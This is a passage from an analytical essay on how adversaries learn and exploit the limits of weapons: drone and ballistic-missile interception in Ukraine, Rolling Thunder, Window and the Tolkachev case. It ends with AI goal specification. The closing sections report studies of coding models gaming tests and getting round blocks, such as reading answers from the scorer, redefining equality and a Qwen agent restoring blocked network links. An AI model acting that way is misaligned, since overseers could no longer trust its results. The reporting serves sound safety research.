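Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi judge that Ukraine's leaders failed to anticipate the change. By late August Ukraine was testing four interceptors designed to catch jet-powered drones. Meduza's *Why Russia’s jet-powered ‘Geran’ drones are so hard to shoot down* (2026) reports that a Ukrainian official told The Wall Street Journal the country had a few hundred suitable drones and needed thousands. Russia had meanwhile begun sending jets towards Kyiv in groups of three to ten, about every half hour. On 27 August the city had air-raid alerts for a total of 15 hours.

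The results against jets have since improved, though unevenly:

- In late September, President Volodymyr Zelensky put the interception rate for jet drones at 57 per cent.
- On 30 September the Air Force reported that it had shot down or jammed 84 per cent of them, a record, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026).
- In late October the General Staff gave a figure of nearly 60 per cent for the Geran-4, and 80 per cent in some attacks, as Murdoch (2026), in *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia’s Geran-4 jet drones, General Staff says*, reported.
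- For October as a whole, about a third of the jets got through, according to Katola (2026), in *From laser to F-16 cannon*. She also describes six ways in which Ukraine shot jets down within 13 days in November, including a laser that is not yet ready for mass production.
- In the last full week of November Ukraine shot down 77 per cent, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*.

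If the November figure is accurate, Ukraine needed about five months to recover much of what its air defences had lost. But 255 jets still escaped that week. Russia also kept varying its attacks. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) describes systematic changes of route and altitude throughout October.

### What each change cost Russia

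| Change | What it made harder for Ukraine | What it cost Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Cruising above 2 km | Hitting drones with machine guns | Radar sees the drones more easily, and moisture at that height weakened their bodies |
| Flying at 10 to 100 m | Detecting drones in time | The drones come within range of guns, and some need an operator |
| Jet engines | Catching drones with interceptors | Engines are expensive and often imported, fuel use is higher, and the drones show up more clearly on radar and heat sensors |

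Russia reduced some of these drawbacks. Oleksiy's team reported that newer Shaheds had a coating against moisture. The jet engine's drawbacks are more lasting. Kolesnyk considers jets most effective at ranges of 200 to 600 km, and the airframe needs reinforcement, which adds weight. Skurativskyi points out that the hot engine is a good target for shoulder-fired missiles.

Even so, Russia kept paying for jet-powered Shaheds. They made up at most 20 per cent of the Shaheds it launched when Skurativskyi gave his interview, and more than half of all the drones it launched over four days at the end of August. Euromaidan Press expects them to remain a supplement, because propeller drones are cheaper for mass attacks and fly farther.

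Russia could also return to an older method at any time. Conventional drones had become more common again by October, according to Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi. Ukraine therefore has to keep its machine-gun teams and ordinary interceptors while it pays for faster ones. The Go programs in the previous section had a similar problem because each repair had to work against both old and new attacks, but retraining a program doesn't require thousands of people on duty at night.

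### What an interception rate counts

The reported success rate of an air defence depends on which outcomes count as successes. On the night of 16 June 2025, Russia launched 440 drones, missiles and decoys. The Ukrainian Air Force reported that it had neutralised 428 of them, or 97 per cent. It had shot down 262, or 60 per cent of those launched, and listed the other 166 as "lost".

A drone recorded as lost may have crashed after jamming or may have been a decoy with no warhead. About half the Shahed-type drones on Ukrainian radar in spring 2025 were dummies, according to The Kyiv Independent, and many of them were recorded as lost. A higher share of decoys can therefore raise the interception rate without making anyone safer.

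For the last full week of November, Vivdych reports that 77 per cent of jet-powered drones were "shot down" and 91 per cent of other drones were "neutralized". Some of that gap may come from counting jammed drones in only one of the figures. For the previous winter, Meduza reports that Ukraine was shooting down 95 to 98 per cent of propeller-driven Shaheds, while the ministry's rates for all weapons were 82.5 per cent in January and 85.6 per cent in February. Missiles explain little of that difference if their share of the total was as small as in March, about 2 per cent.

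An interception rate also doesn't account for the number of weapons launched. In January 2025 Ukraine stopped 96.6 per cent of about 2,600 weapons, and about 90 got through. In March 2026 it stopped 89.9 per cent of about 6,600, and 665 got through. Ukraine stopped more than twice as many weapons in March 2026 as in January 2025, but more than seven times as many got through.

Nearly all these numbers come from the Ukrainian military, which has reasons to look effective to its own public and short of equipment to its allies. Outside analysts mostly rework the same daily reports, so their agreement with the Air Force isn't independent confirmation.

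### Iskander missiles and Patriot

The Iskander-M is Russia's main short-range ballistic missile, and the North Korean KN-23 is similar. The American Patriot is the only system in Ukrainian service that can stop them, according to Associated Press' *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (2026). Patriot is more relevant here than a machine gun because its software has to predict where the target will be. Ihnat said in May 2025 that a missile's manoeuvres in flight make that prediction harder, though not impossible. Any such prediction needs an assumption about how targets move. Patriot's engineers have not published what they verified about that assumption, so here too outsiders see only how the system performs.

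In August 2025 a US inspector general's report cited a Defense Intelligence Agency finding that Ukraine was struggling to use Patriot consistently because Russian missiles now changed trajectory and manoeuvred. The War Zone's *Ukraine’s Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles* gives the report's two examples. Ukraine shot down one of seven ballistic missiles on 28 June and stopped seven of thirteen on 9 July.

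The Financial Times then reported that the interception rate had fallen from 37 per cent in August to 6 per cent in September. Ukrainian and Western officials told the newspaper that the missiles now dived steeply or turned sharply just before the target, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Upgrades Missiles to Evade Ukraine’s Patriot Defenses*. One of the Western officials said the falling rate was the first sign of an upgrade.

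The London think tank RUSI examined the claim in RUSI's *Iskander*, using data that a Ukrainian researcher, Petro Ivaniuk, had compiled. For the Iskander-M and KN-23 the figures for 2025 are:

| Period in 2025 | Missiles launched | Intercepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to the start of summer | 128 | 20 | 15.6% |
| June to September | 179 | 67 | 37.4% |
| 1 to 24 October | 78 | 14 | 17.9% |

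These figures make the upgrade's effect harder to judge. Ihnat described the manoeuvres in May, and the inspector general's report covered April to June, but Ukraine's results over the whole summer were more than twice as good as in the spring. If manoeuvring caused the later decline, then either Russia improved it again around September, or somebody had improved Patriot in between and the benefit didn't last. Both explanations are plausible, and Ihnat said in May that he thought Ukraine's partners were working on the problem, but the published accounts don't document either.

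The averages also depend on a few nights. Ukraine intercepted no ballistic missiles in 36 of the 50 attacks that summer, while six engagements produced 52 of the 67 interceptions. If Patriot had stopped each missile independently with the same 37 per cent chance, a single missile would have got through 63 per cent of the time, and all the missiles in a group of four only 16 per cent of the time. The average attack had between three and four missiles, yet Ukraine intercepted none in 72 per cent of attacks.

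According to RUSI, Ukraine often stops either all the missiles in an attack or none. From September 2022 to October 2025, stopping none was far more common. Of 345 attacks with Iskander or air-launched Kinzhal missiles, Ukraine intercepted no missiles in 273 and all or most of them in 18. The other 54 fell in between.

One likely reason is that Ukraine had only about six Patriot batteries. A missile aimed at a town without one gets through however well Patriot works, so the national interception rate can change when Russia picks different targets. If Patriot stops half the missiles aimed at places it covers, and Russia aims 60 of every 100 missiles at such places, the national rate is 30 per cent. If Russia then aims only 30 of every 100 there, the rate falls to 15 per cent with no change in either weapon.

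RUSI tried to allow for this by looking separately at places known to have Patriot, such as Kyiv and Odesa. It still found a downward trend, with no month of very high interception rates in 2025. That is the best evidence of a real change, though it doesn't show whether the batteries had enough interceptors.

### Three explanations for the decline

The first explanation that RUSI considered is a steeper flight path. A missile that climbs higher comes down faster, which leaves the defenders less time and lets the missile turn harder, because the force available for turning grows with the square of the speed. The steeper path shortens the missile's range, but many Iskander targets in 2025 lay within 150 to 200 km of Russian-held territory. One objection to this explanation is that the newer Patriot interceptor, the PAC-3, has hit test targets much faster than an Iskander, so it should be able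 to follow sharp turns. The older PAC-2 GEM-T, which Ukraine also uses, may cope less well.

Better decoys are another possible explanation. An Iskander can carry six, and improved decoys would fit the reports of a software upgrade better than a steeper path would. Misleading the PAC-3's seeker would probably require some knowledge of how it processes signals, so if this explanation is right, Russia probably learned something about how Patriot works internally as well as about its results. RUSI found the explanation plausible but had no concrete evidence for it beyond the reports of a software upgrade.

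RUSI was least convinced by the idea that Russia overwhelms Patriot with many weapons at once. On 29 October 2025 Russia launched more than 700 drones and missiles, and Ukraine's defences stopped none of the nine ballistic missiles among them. But Ukraine had faced large mixed attacks since the start of the war, and on some readings of the data it does better against Iskanders when more of them arrive.

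None of the three requires Russia to have discovered Patriot's limits by probing. In 2019, years before Patriot reached Ukraine, a Russian engineering association described the Iskander's path as constantly changing. The War Zone notes that it is unclear why Russia would not have used this ability more fully from the beginning. It also points out that every use of Patriot in combat gives opponents a chance to collect intelligence and build countermeasures, but the published accounts don't establish what Russia collected or whether it used the results.

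The uneven results also make planning harder for Russia. RUSI argues that a planner can't use the average rate to calculate how many missiles will guarantee a hit. This matters little against Ukraine, because Russia can attack the same target again another night. In a war with NATO, Russia would need to destroy some targets early, much like the harbour gun's attacker, who has only one chance.

### Empty launchers in 2026

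By autumn 2026 Ukraine was stopping even fewer ballistic missiles. In October it intercepted 11 Iskander-M and KN-23 missiles, about 7 per cent of the ballistic missiles Russia launched (Axe, *How can Ukraine defend against 190 ballistic missiles a month?*, 2026). From September to late November it intercepted 26 of an estimated 331 ballistic and hypersonic missiles, or 8 per cent (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months*, 2026).

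The 8 per cent interception rate may be slightly too low. The 26 interceptions match the ministry's monthly counts for the Iskander-M and KN-23 alone. The ministry also listed nine intercepted Zircons, a hypersonic anti-ship missile, in September and October. If the 331 launches include Zircons, the rate should be nearer 11 per cent. A research group estimated the number of launches, because the Air Force hasn't published a total.

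A shortage of interceptors could produce a rate this low without any new Russian trick. In October Zelensky said that Ukraine had to stop about 150 ballistic missiles a month and was receiving 12 Patriot missiles a month from the United States (Taradiuk, 2026, *Ukraine receives 12 Patriot missiles per month from US, Zelensky says*). If each of the 12 hit its target, Ukraine would stop 8 per cent. Ukraine may have had other stocks, but it may also have received fewer than 12, since the Financial Times reported in November that Washington had not approved the PAC-3 shipments scheduled for September to December.

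Much of the interceptor shortage stems from the US-Israeli war with Iran, which used up large numbers of interceptors, rather than from Russian missile design. The Associated Press estimated in August that the American Patriot stock had fallen by at least 65 per cent.

One night in August gives the shortage explanation some direct support. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Resumes Intercepting Russian Iskander-M/KN-23 Missiles* (2026) reported that Ukraine shot down seven Iskander-M or KN-23 missiles on 27 August, within days of Zelensky announcing that a few more Patriot missiles had arrived. More interceptors of the same kind wouldn't have helped much if the Russian missiles had become nearly impossible to hit. But this was a single night, the account doesn't say how many missiles Russia launched, and Russia had also introduced a new version of the Iskander that summer. An outsider would need to know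 how many interceptors Ukraine launched at each missile to tell whether missiles got through because the Patriots missed or because they had nothing to fire.

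## Historical records: limits learned from rules, captured equipment and spies

Historians of older wars can read the kinds of documents that are still secret in the war in Ukraine. In the three episodes below, North Vietnam took advantage of American bombing rules, British paratroopers seized parts of a German radar, and a Soviet engineer photographed documents for the CIA. In each case, one side knew something about where the other side's weapons would not be used or could not work, although none of the episodes involved an autonomous weapon or a formal guarantee.

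### What American pilots could not bomb

Operation Rolling Thunder was the American bombing of North Vietnam from March 1965 to October 1968. President Lyndon Johnson wanted to keep China and the Soviet Union out of the war and to limit civilian deaths, so his administration put many targets off limits. Parks (1982), in *Rolling Thunder and the Law of War*, describes the main rules:

- Pilots needed White House approval to attack anything within 30 miles of the capital, Hanoi, and were less likely to get it within 10 miles. For the port of Haiphong the distances were 10 and 4 miles.
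- They could not attack within 25 to 30 miles of the Chinese border.
- They could not attack dikes, dams, hydroelectric plants or fishing boats, and bridges needed White House approval.
- The White House told them to avoid targets in populated areas, which commanders soon treated as a ban.
- They could not attack anti-aircraft missile sites in the inner zones around the two cities. In the outer zones they could attack a site that was preparing to fire, but if it stood in a populated area they had to wait until it actually fired.
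- Phuc Yen, the main base for North Vietnam's jet fighters, was off limits until October 1967.

There were also complete pauses in the bombing, including one of 37 days over the winter of 1965–66.

American crews found the rules hard to remember. *The Rules of Defeat* (Drake, 1992) cites an Air Force general who thought crews needed a five-page flip chart for Laos alone. North Vietnam could manage with a much rougher idea of the rules, because it only had to notice where bombs rarely fell.

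### What North Vietnam put there

North Vietnam placed many of its missiles close to Hanoi. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rolling Thunder* (2005) quotes General William Momyer, who commanded the US air force in the region, explaining the advantage. A missile site 10 miles from the city had a range of 17 miles, so it covered targets up to 27 miles out while remaining safe itself. Most of the transport and supply targets the Americans wanted to hit were within 30 miles.

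Parks lists military convoys parked in residential areas, fuel drums stored in villages and along dikes, supplies in Haiphong's cultural centre, and anti-aircraft guns at hospitals. According to Drake, pilots often saw trucks outside the protected zones race back to them. Most American aircraft needed daylight and clear weather to identify targets, so North Vietnam moved supplies at night and in bad weather. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Sanctuaries and Bombing Halts* describes how North Vietnam used the bombing pauses to make repairs and send more troops and supplies towards the front.

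### Whether North Vietnam knew the rules

Much of the evidence comes from American officers who resented the restrictions. Momyer wrote that North Vietnam placed its missiles "knowing" the rules, but he published this ten years after the campaign. Parks was a military lawyer who thought the rules were far stricter than the law required. Neither quotes a North Vietnamese order. Thompson (2000) warns that *To Hanoi and Back*, an official history based mostly on US Air Force records, portrays the North Vietnamese much less clearly than the Americans.

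The position of the missiles proves little by itself. Any government would defend its capital and main port, and in the crowded Red River delta many guns would have stood near houses whatever the Americans decided.

Other choices are harder to explain without the rules. Admiral Ulysses Sharp, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, said that photographs showed city streets lined with oil drums. Storing fuel this way is dangerous unless one is fairly sure that the street won't be bombed. Parks cites John Colvin, the British consul general in Hanoi in 1966 and 1967, who described heavy storage of military supplies around foreign embassies. Colvin lived in the city and had no part in the American dispute. His account also fits the way the White House chose targets, since danger to foreigners was one of the four factors it considered.

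North Vietnam learned some of the limits on American bombing from public statements. The Johnson administration repeatedly said that it would not bomb the dikes, and Parks reports that North Vietnam then put more guns and fuel on them, though he gives no dates or counts. John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, wanted North Vietnam to notice that its missile sites were also being spared. He wrote in 1965 that leaving them alone would be "a signal to North Vietnam not to use them", but in July of that year a missile shot down an American fighter.

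North Vietnam very probably knew the broad rules and moved fuel, trucks and supplies because of them. The record doesn't show which rules it learned from public statements and which from watching the raids.

### What the restrictions cost

American reconnaissance had located 56 missile sites in North Vietnam by the end of 1965, and Drake counts 270 by the end of 1967. But about 5,000 missiles brought down only 101 aircraft, while guns caused some 68 per cent of American losses. The missiles did more damage indirectly, because pilots flew lower to avoid them and came within range of the guns.

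The Americans could see what was happening but changed the rules slowly. They first bombed the large fuel depots at Hanoi and Haiphong in June 1966, after North Vietnam had dispersed some of the fuel. They began attacking the main fighter bases in April 1967. They left the guns on the dikes largely alone until 1972, when they used weapons that killed the crews without breaching the dikes.

The limits served a purpose, which partly explains this delay. Drake, who is very critical of the rules, accepts that they helped keep China and the Soviet Union out of the war. He also thinks there is too little evidence to say the bombing would have succeeded without them.

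### Restraint as shelter

An autonomous weapon can create the same problem. Suppose its designers program it never to fire within 200 metres of a hospital or at anything it classifies as an ambulance. An opponent who learns these rules can shelter near hospitals and disguise its vehicles as ambulances. The more reliably the weapon follows the rules, the better these tactics work. North Vietnam ran some risk that Johnson would change his mind, but software applies the same rule until somebody changes it.

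Keeping such rules secret would achieve little, since many of them follow from published law and an opponent can see what the weapon spares. A human commander can instead warn the opponent that a protection will be lifted. Under the Geneva Conventions of 1949, a hospital used for acts harmful to the enemy can lose its protection after a warning and a reasonable time to comply. Parks complains that Washington never issued such warnings. The owner of an autonomous weapon would have to decide who may lift a protection and how quickly. If the weapon could do so itself, an opponent might try to trick it into firing on a working hospital.

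The law also limits imitation. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means gaining the enemy's trust in a legal protection while intending to betray it. Soldiers who pose as civilians to get close and attack commit perfidy. Camouflage and decoys are lawful, so a crew may disguise a gun as a bush, but it may not disguise the gun as an ambulance and open fire. The drafters had human enemies in mind and did not specify whether fooling only a machine counts as gaining an enemy's trust.

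Parking a convoy in a residential street isn't perfidy, because it deceives nobody, but other rules forbid using civilians as a shield. One of those rules already bound North Vietnam, and according to Parks, Hanoi ignored a Red Cross warning about its use of civilians. Parks holds the side that uses the shield solely responsible for the civilian deaths, but under the 1977 protocol the attacker must still take precautions to spare civilians. A weapon's designers therefore can't drop a protection just because the opponent abuses it.

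### A radar from Bruneval

Germany used the Würzburg radar to direct anti-aircraft guns and, later, night fighters against British bombers. On the night of 27 February 1942, about 120 British paratroopers landed near Bruneval on the French coast, where one of these radars stood close to a cliff. A Royal Air Force mechanic dismantled the parts he could carry, and boats took the party home. Two of the men died and the Germans captured six.

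British aircraft had already picked up transmissions at about 53 centimetres, the Würzburg's wavelength. The captured parts confirmed the wavelength and showed how far operators could retune the radar to escape jamming.

The Germans knew about the loss by the next morning, but they could not quickly replace a radar that much of their air defence relied on. R. V. Jones, the British intelligence scientist who had asked for the raid, writes in his memoir *Most Secret War* (1978) that the Germans put barbed wire around other radar stations, which made them easier to spot in aerial photographs.

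### Why Britain waited to use Window

Britain already had a method that worked against the Würzburg. A strip of metal foil about half as long as a radar's wavelength strongly reflects the radar's signal. An aircraft could therefore drop a bundle of strips, each roughly 27 centimetres long, to produce an echo like a bomber's. Thousands of bundles could hide a whole raid. The British called the strips "Window" and were ready to use them by the spring of 1942.

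The British waited more than a year to use the strips because anyone who found them on the ground could copy them. British radars were vulnerable too, and the officers responsible for defending Britain feared a new German bombing campaign. Germany had meanwhile tested the same idea under the name Düppel. Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, stopped the work because he feared Britain would learn of it. His decision also held back German research on a defence.

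By the summer of 1943 Germany had fewer bombers to send against Britain, better British radars were on the way, and Churchill approved the use of Window. Britain's Bomber Command first dropped it over Hamburg on 24 July. Bomber Command had lost about 6 per cent of the aircraft it sent on earlier raids against the city.

| Raid on Hamburg, 1943 | Bombers sent | Bombers lost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
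| 24–25 July | 791 | 12 | 1.5% |
| 27–28 July | 787 | 17 | 2.2% |
| 29–30 July | 777 | 28 | 3.6% |
| 2–3 August | 740 | 30 | 4.1% |

Losses nearly tripled in nine days. A violent thunderstorm caused some of the losses on the last night, but the Germans were also changing their tactics. Instead of guiding each fighter by radar to one bomber, controllers broadcast the raid's general position and let the pilots search. Single-seat fighters hunted by the light of fires and searchlights, a method Germany had begun trying shortly before Hamburg.

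New equipment took longer, but over the following months German night fighters received a radar with a much longer wavelength, which the existing strips hardly affected. In March 1944 Bomber Command lost 95 of the 795 aircraft it sent to Nuremberg, or 12 per cent. In July a German crew carrying the new radar landed in England by mistake, and the British soon had strips of the right length for it.

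Britain had been right that Germany would also drop strips to confuse radar. German bombers were doing so over England by October 1943, but there were too few of them to matter much. The result might have been worse in 1942, so Britain gained some safety by delaying its own use of the strips, which it called Window. But it also lost bombers during the delay that Window could have saved, though nobody can say exactly how many.

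The dates and losses in this story are well documented. The arguments about the delay are less certain, because Jones, who wrote one of the best-known accounts, had pressed for Window's use.

### What Tolkachev gave the CIA

*Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003) is the CIA's own account of Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Moscow institute that designed military radars. He first approached the CIA in January 1977, but the agency held back for more than a year because it feared he was bait set by the KGB, the Soviet security service. From his first meeting with the CIA, on New Year's Day 1979, onward, he handed over hundreds of rolls of film and hundreds of pages of notes. He photographed many of the documents at home during his lunch break.

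They covered the latest Soviet anti-aircraft missiles and fighter radars, often before the weapons were in service, and included results of tests of how well the radars resisted jamming. A report of such tests is perhaps the closest thing in these three episodes to a leaked verified envelope, since it records how the radar performed and under what conditions engineers tested it. An internal CIA memorandum called this material unique because satellites and intercepted signals could not supply it.

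Some of Tolkachev's other intelligence confirmed what the Americans already believed. Hoffman (2015) writes in the prologue of *The Billion Dollar Spy* that Tolkachev confirmed that American bombers and cruise missiles could fly under Soviet radar. This was still valuable, because a country about to spend billions on low-flying weapons wants to be sure that the gap in radar coverage exists.

The Americans acted on the material while Tolkachev was still working. By December 1979 the Air Force had completely reversed its plans for an electronics package on one of its newest fighters. Keeler, in *Verifying Tolkachev*, recalls an officer who turned some of the stolen blueprints into working hardware in his home laboratory, then had the Air Force change what it was buying.

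### How the Soviet Union found out

Nothing in Royden's account suggests that Tolkachev was exposed because American electronics fitted secret Soviet designs suspiciously well, though the KGB could have noticed this. In April 1983 security staff at his institute asked for a list of everyone with access to information about a fighter's target-recognition system, which he had given the CIA the month before. Expecting arrest, he burned his equipment and carried a poison pill, but nobody came. The CIA concluded that its customers could not have leaked the information, because it had not sent them any of it until June. Royden points out that this does not rule out a leak from inside the CIA.

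Edward Lee Howard, whom the CIA had trained to handle Tolkachev's case and then dismissed, betrayed him to the KGB, which most likely led to his arrest. Howard met the KGB in September 1984 and again in April 1985, and Royden can't say at which meeting he gave Tolkachev away. The KGB arrested Tolkachev in the first half of 1985, after he had supplied secrets for more than six years.

The Soviet Union did not learn everything it had lost when it caught Tolkachev. He had replaced the card listing the documents he had borrowed with a clean copy forged by the CIA. He also wanted poison so that, if caught, he could not reveal how much he had passed on. A weapon's owner who doesn't know which limits have leaked has to replace too much or risk replacing too little.

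In a July 1980 memorandum, the CIA estimated that even if the Soviet Union caught Tolkachev, his information would keep its value for at least eight to ten years, the time needed to design, test and deploy replacement technology. One analyst recalled that American analysts kept using the material until about 1990. That fits the estimate, but it is a single recollection, and Royden describes no Soviet redesign.

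### How far to trust the CIA's account

Royden was a senior CIA officer who worked from files that remain classified, and the agency has an interest in a success story. It later released 944 pages to Hoffman for his book, *The Billion Dollar Spy*, but these mostly concern how it ran the operation, according to a review by Dujmovic (2016). The title's "billion" comes from an Air Force estimate that Tolkachev had saved about $2 billion in research and development. The Washington Times (2015) reports that the Air Force gave this figure when asked by Gus Hathaway, the CIA officer who had pressed his superiors to accept Tolkachev.

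Fischer (2015), a former chief historian of the CIA, argues that the KGB invented Tolkachev to fool the Americans. The best evidence against this is the Soviet record of a leadership meeting in September 1986, which the National Security Archive (2016) published. At the meeting, the head of the KGB told Mikhail Gorbachev that Tolkachev had been executed the day before and that he had given the enemy "very important military-technical secrets". If Fischer were right, the KGB would have been deceiving its own government in private. American checks also count against a hoax, since Tolkachev's first reports agreed fully with what the United States knew from photographs and intercepted signals.

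This makes it very likely that the secrets were real, but their military value is less certain because the two countries never fought. Hoffman points to 1991, when American fighters shot down 39 of Iraq's Soviet-built aircraft without a loss of their own in air combat, but he accepts that this result had many causes.

### How long the secrets lasted

| What the other side learned | When it could use the knowledge | How the owner found out | How soon the owner adapted |
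|---|---|---|---|
| American bombing rules | 1965 to 1968, less as the rules loosened | Pilots and photographs showed it during the campaign | In steps, from 1966 to 1972 |
| The Würzburg's wavelengths | From February 1942, though Window came 17 months later | The radar was gone the next morning | Tactics within days of Hamburg, new radar within months |
| Soviet radar and missile designs | From 1978 to about 1990 | A former CIA officer told the KGB in 1984 or 1985 | Unknown, but the CIA expected eight to ten years |

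Finding out quickly didn't guarantee a quick response. Germany knew about the Bruneval raid within hours, but the Würzburg radar was still vulnerable 17 months later. The time needed to adapt depended more on what had to change. Pilots could change tactics in days, much as Russian crews changed their drones' altitude over Ukraine, while a new generation of radars took years. The American government could have changed its rules overnight but had reasons to keep them.

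Three famous cases can't show how often secrets are discovered, because historians seldom write about secrets that were kept. Suppose 90 of every 100 such secrets are kept and 10 are discovered, and historians are nine times as likely to write about a discovered one. Half of the published stories would then be about discovered secrets, and a reader might think that half of all secrets are discovered.

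Historical records omit leaks that nobody discovered, so leaks look rarer than they are. If no traitor had named Tolkachev and the CIA had kept its files closed, historians would not know about him, and Soviet engineers would have kept believing that the limits of their radars were secret.

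## Comparison with the nearest unblocked strategy in goal specification

Designers of AI systems face a similar problem even without an adversary. When they see that a system is about to pursue its goal in a harmful way and forbid that method, the system picks a very similar one that the ban doesn't cover. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem. The most promising remedies depend on controlling the agent that searches for a way around the ban, and weapons engineers don't have that control over an adversary.

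### How the argument works

Suppose an agent scores every option with a function U and picks the highest-scoring one, X. Its designers dislike X, so they subtract a penalty P from every option in some category that contains X. Yudkowsky argues in the Arbital article *Nearest unblocked strategy* that the new best option may well be X′, the option most similar to X that escapes the penalty. X scored well because of its effects, and close variants tend to have nearly the same effects.

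Suppose an AI has the goal of making people happy. It scores giving them heroin at 90, giving them cocaine at 88 and telling them jokes at 20. A penalty of 100 lowers heroin to −10. The AI then chooses cocaine, and it won't choose jokes until penalties bring every other option below 20.

Yudkowsky tells a longer story about such an AI, which at first organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. When its programmers make it more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. They notice every harmful plan except the last in time to add a penalty for it.

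| What the programmers penalise | What the AI plans next |
|---|---|
| Giving people heroin | Giving them cocaine |
| Giving people any drug on a list | Inventing a drug that isn't on the list |
| Forcing any psychoactive drug on people | Building a separate machine to give them heroin |
| Machines forcing heroin on people | Paying humans to do it |
| Anyone giving people such drugs against their will | Advertising heroin so that people take it voluntarily |
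| AIs persuading people to use drugs | Helping landladies again, and later altering human brains to produce their own opiates |

A patch can appear to work until the AI becomes clever enough to think of the next variant. Programmers who test the AI right after a patch may therefore find nothing wrong. By the end of the story, the AI is so capable that they can't edit it against its will, so they can't add another penalty.

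Yudkowsky points out that people sometimes do the same. When a new law ends a profitable practice, they often switch to a similar one that barely complies.

### When to expect it

The argument has three preconditions:

- The agent chooses options for their consequences, or searches in some other way that can find a substitute with the same appeal as the blocked option.
- The domain is rich, meaning that it contains too many similar options for the designers to check. Tic-tac-toe isn't rich, because a designer who forbids the centre square can go through every other square and confirm that none is nearly equivalent.
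- The designers have no complete definition of what they value. A chess program does have an exact definition of winning, so its designers don't need an endless series of patches to tell it which positions are good.

A weapon's opponent meets the first condition, but whether the second is met depends on the weapon. The harbour gun's guarantee has only two limits, whereas an opponent can try more disguises than anyone can list against a system that recognises people by their appearance.

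The third condition doesn't matter much when there is an opponent. The harbour's defenders know exactly what they want, which is to keep every craft from reaching the ship. Go also has an exact definition of winning, yet researchers still beat one repaired Go program after another. Yudkowsky's remark about chess concerns a program pursuing its own goal, whereas the Go programs had a correct goal but played badly in situations an adversary had looked for.

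In a discussion below the article, Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, agreed with most of the argument. But he doubted that anyone would build a system to maximise something and rule out bad solutions with improvised penalties, because that approach looked "totally doomed". Yudkowsky expected that advanced agents would still end up maximising something over a rich space of options. The coding agents of 2026 are fairly close to the design Christiano thought people would avoid, since developers reward them for passing tests and then block the ways of cheating that they discover.

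### Learning a rule from its patches

In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong suggests that an AI could treat patches as examples of a more general rule. He imagines a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. Its designers forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one. They forbid that too, then red vases, then black ones with enamel. If the robot could infer what these patches have in common, it would stop breaking vases altogether.

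Armstrong hoped that a more varied set of patches might support much wider inferences. An AI given rules against vacuuming the cat, using bleach on paintings and obeying drunk people might infer that it shouldn't imprison small children. He left open whether designers could supply enough patches for this, and whether the AI would learn to manipulate people instead. In a later comment he wrote that he no longer really agreed with the post.

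One commenter was optimistic because neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replied that the harmful pattern is sometimes the simpler one. If people reward a robot by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of its rewards is that they come from the button. A robot that learns this may try to get the button pressed by any means available.

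An AI that infers the right rule must still follow it. Recent experiments on coding models suggest that following the rule is now harder than inferring it.

### What happened when researchers forbade cheating

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave AI models programming tasks with tests that contradicted the written instructions, so any program that passed had cheated. When the prompt forbade only changes to the tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85 per cent of the tasks in one collection. A stricter prompt told them to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to tailor their code to pass it. With that prompt, the rates fell to 1 per cent for GPT-5 and 33 per cent for o3.

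Neither model reliably extended the narrow ban to other kinds of cheating, although both did much better once the researchers wrote out the general rule. This isn't a full test of Armstrong's idea, since he wanted the AI to learn from many patches. The stricter prompt helped less on larger software projects, where GPT-5 still cheated on 54 per cent of tasks, compared with 66 per cent under a looser prompt.

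In other cases a model recognised that it was cheating and cheated anyway. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a task in which o3 was supposed to write a fast program. Instead, it wrote code that found the correct answer in the scoring system's memory and returned it. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan matched the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

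On another task, METR tried adding instructions to the prompt and ran each version 20 times. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces the results. With the original prompt, o3 planned to cheat in 80 per cent of runs. The rate was still 80 per cent when METR added "Please do not cheat", and 95 per cent when it asked o3 to use only methods that the designer likely intended. With so few runs, the increase could be due to chance, but a large reduction would probably have shown up.

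An instruction that names the exact exploit is more effective. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) found in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* that such instructions reduced cheating in every model they tested except one that already cheated rarely. The instructions nearly eliminated cheating in a simulated sales job, but some cheating remained in other settings. The researchers also point out that designers of real systems wouldn't know every exploit in advance.

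An instruction can also lose its effect if training keeps rewarding what it forbids. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four models with a test system that the models could fool. Prohibitions in the prompt delayed and reduced the cheating but didn't prevent it.

An agent that ignores an instruction hasn't looked for an unblocked strategy, because nothing blocked the old one. Yudkowsky's argument applies more directly when designers enforce the instruction. Zhong and colleagues enforced a ban on editing tests by giving models read-only access to them, but some models still cheated by recognising a particular test and returning the expected answer, or by redefining "equals" so that every comparison succeeded.

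The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how Qwen, a Chinese developer, trained an agent to repair faults in public software, for which the correct repair was often available online. Qwen first removed the links from each local copy to its online original, along with other traces of later versions. As training continued, the agent learned to restore the link or download the project again with other commands. Cutting off the network would have prevented legitimate work, such as installing software, so Qwen instead blocked every command that contained both the project's web address and a word used for network access. Staff who then read through the agent's runs found that the cheating had effectively stopped.

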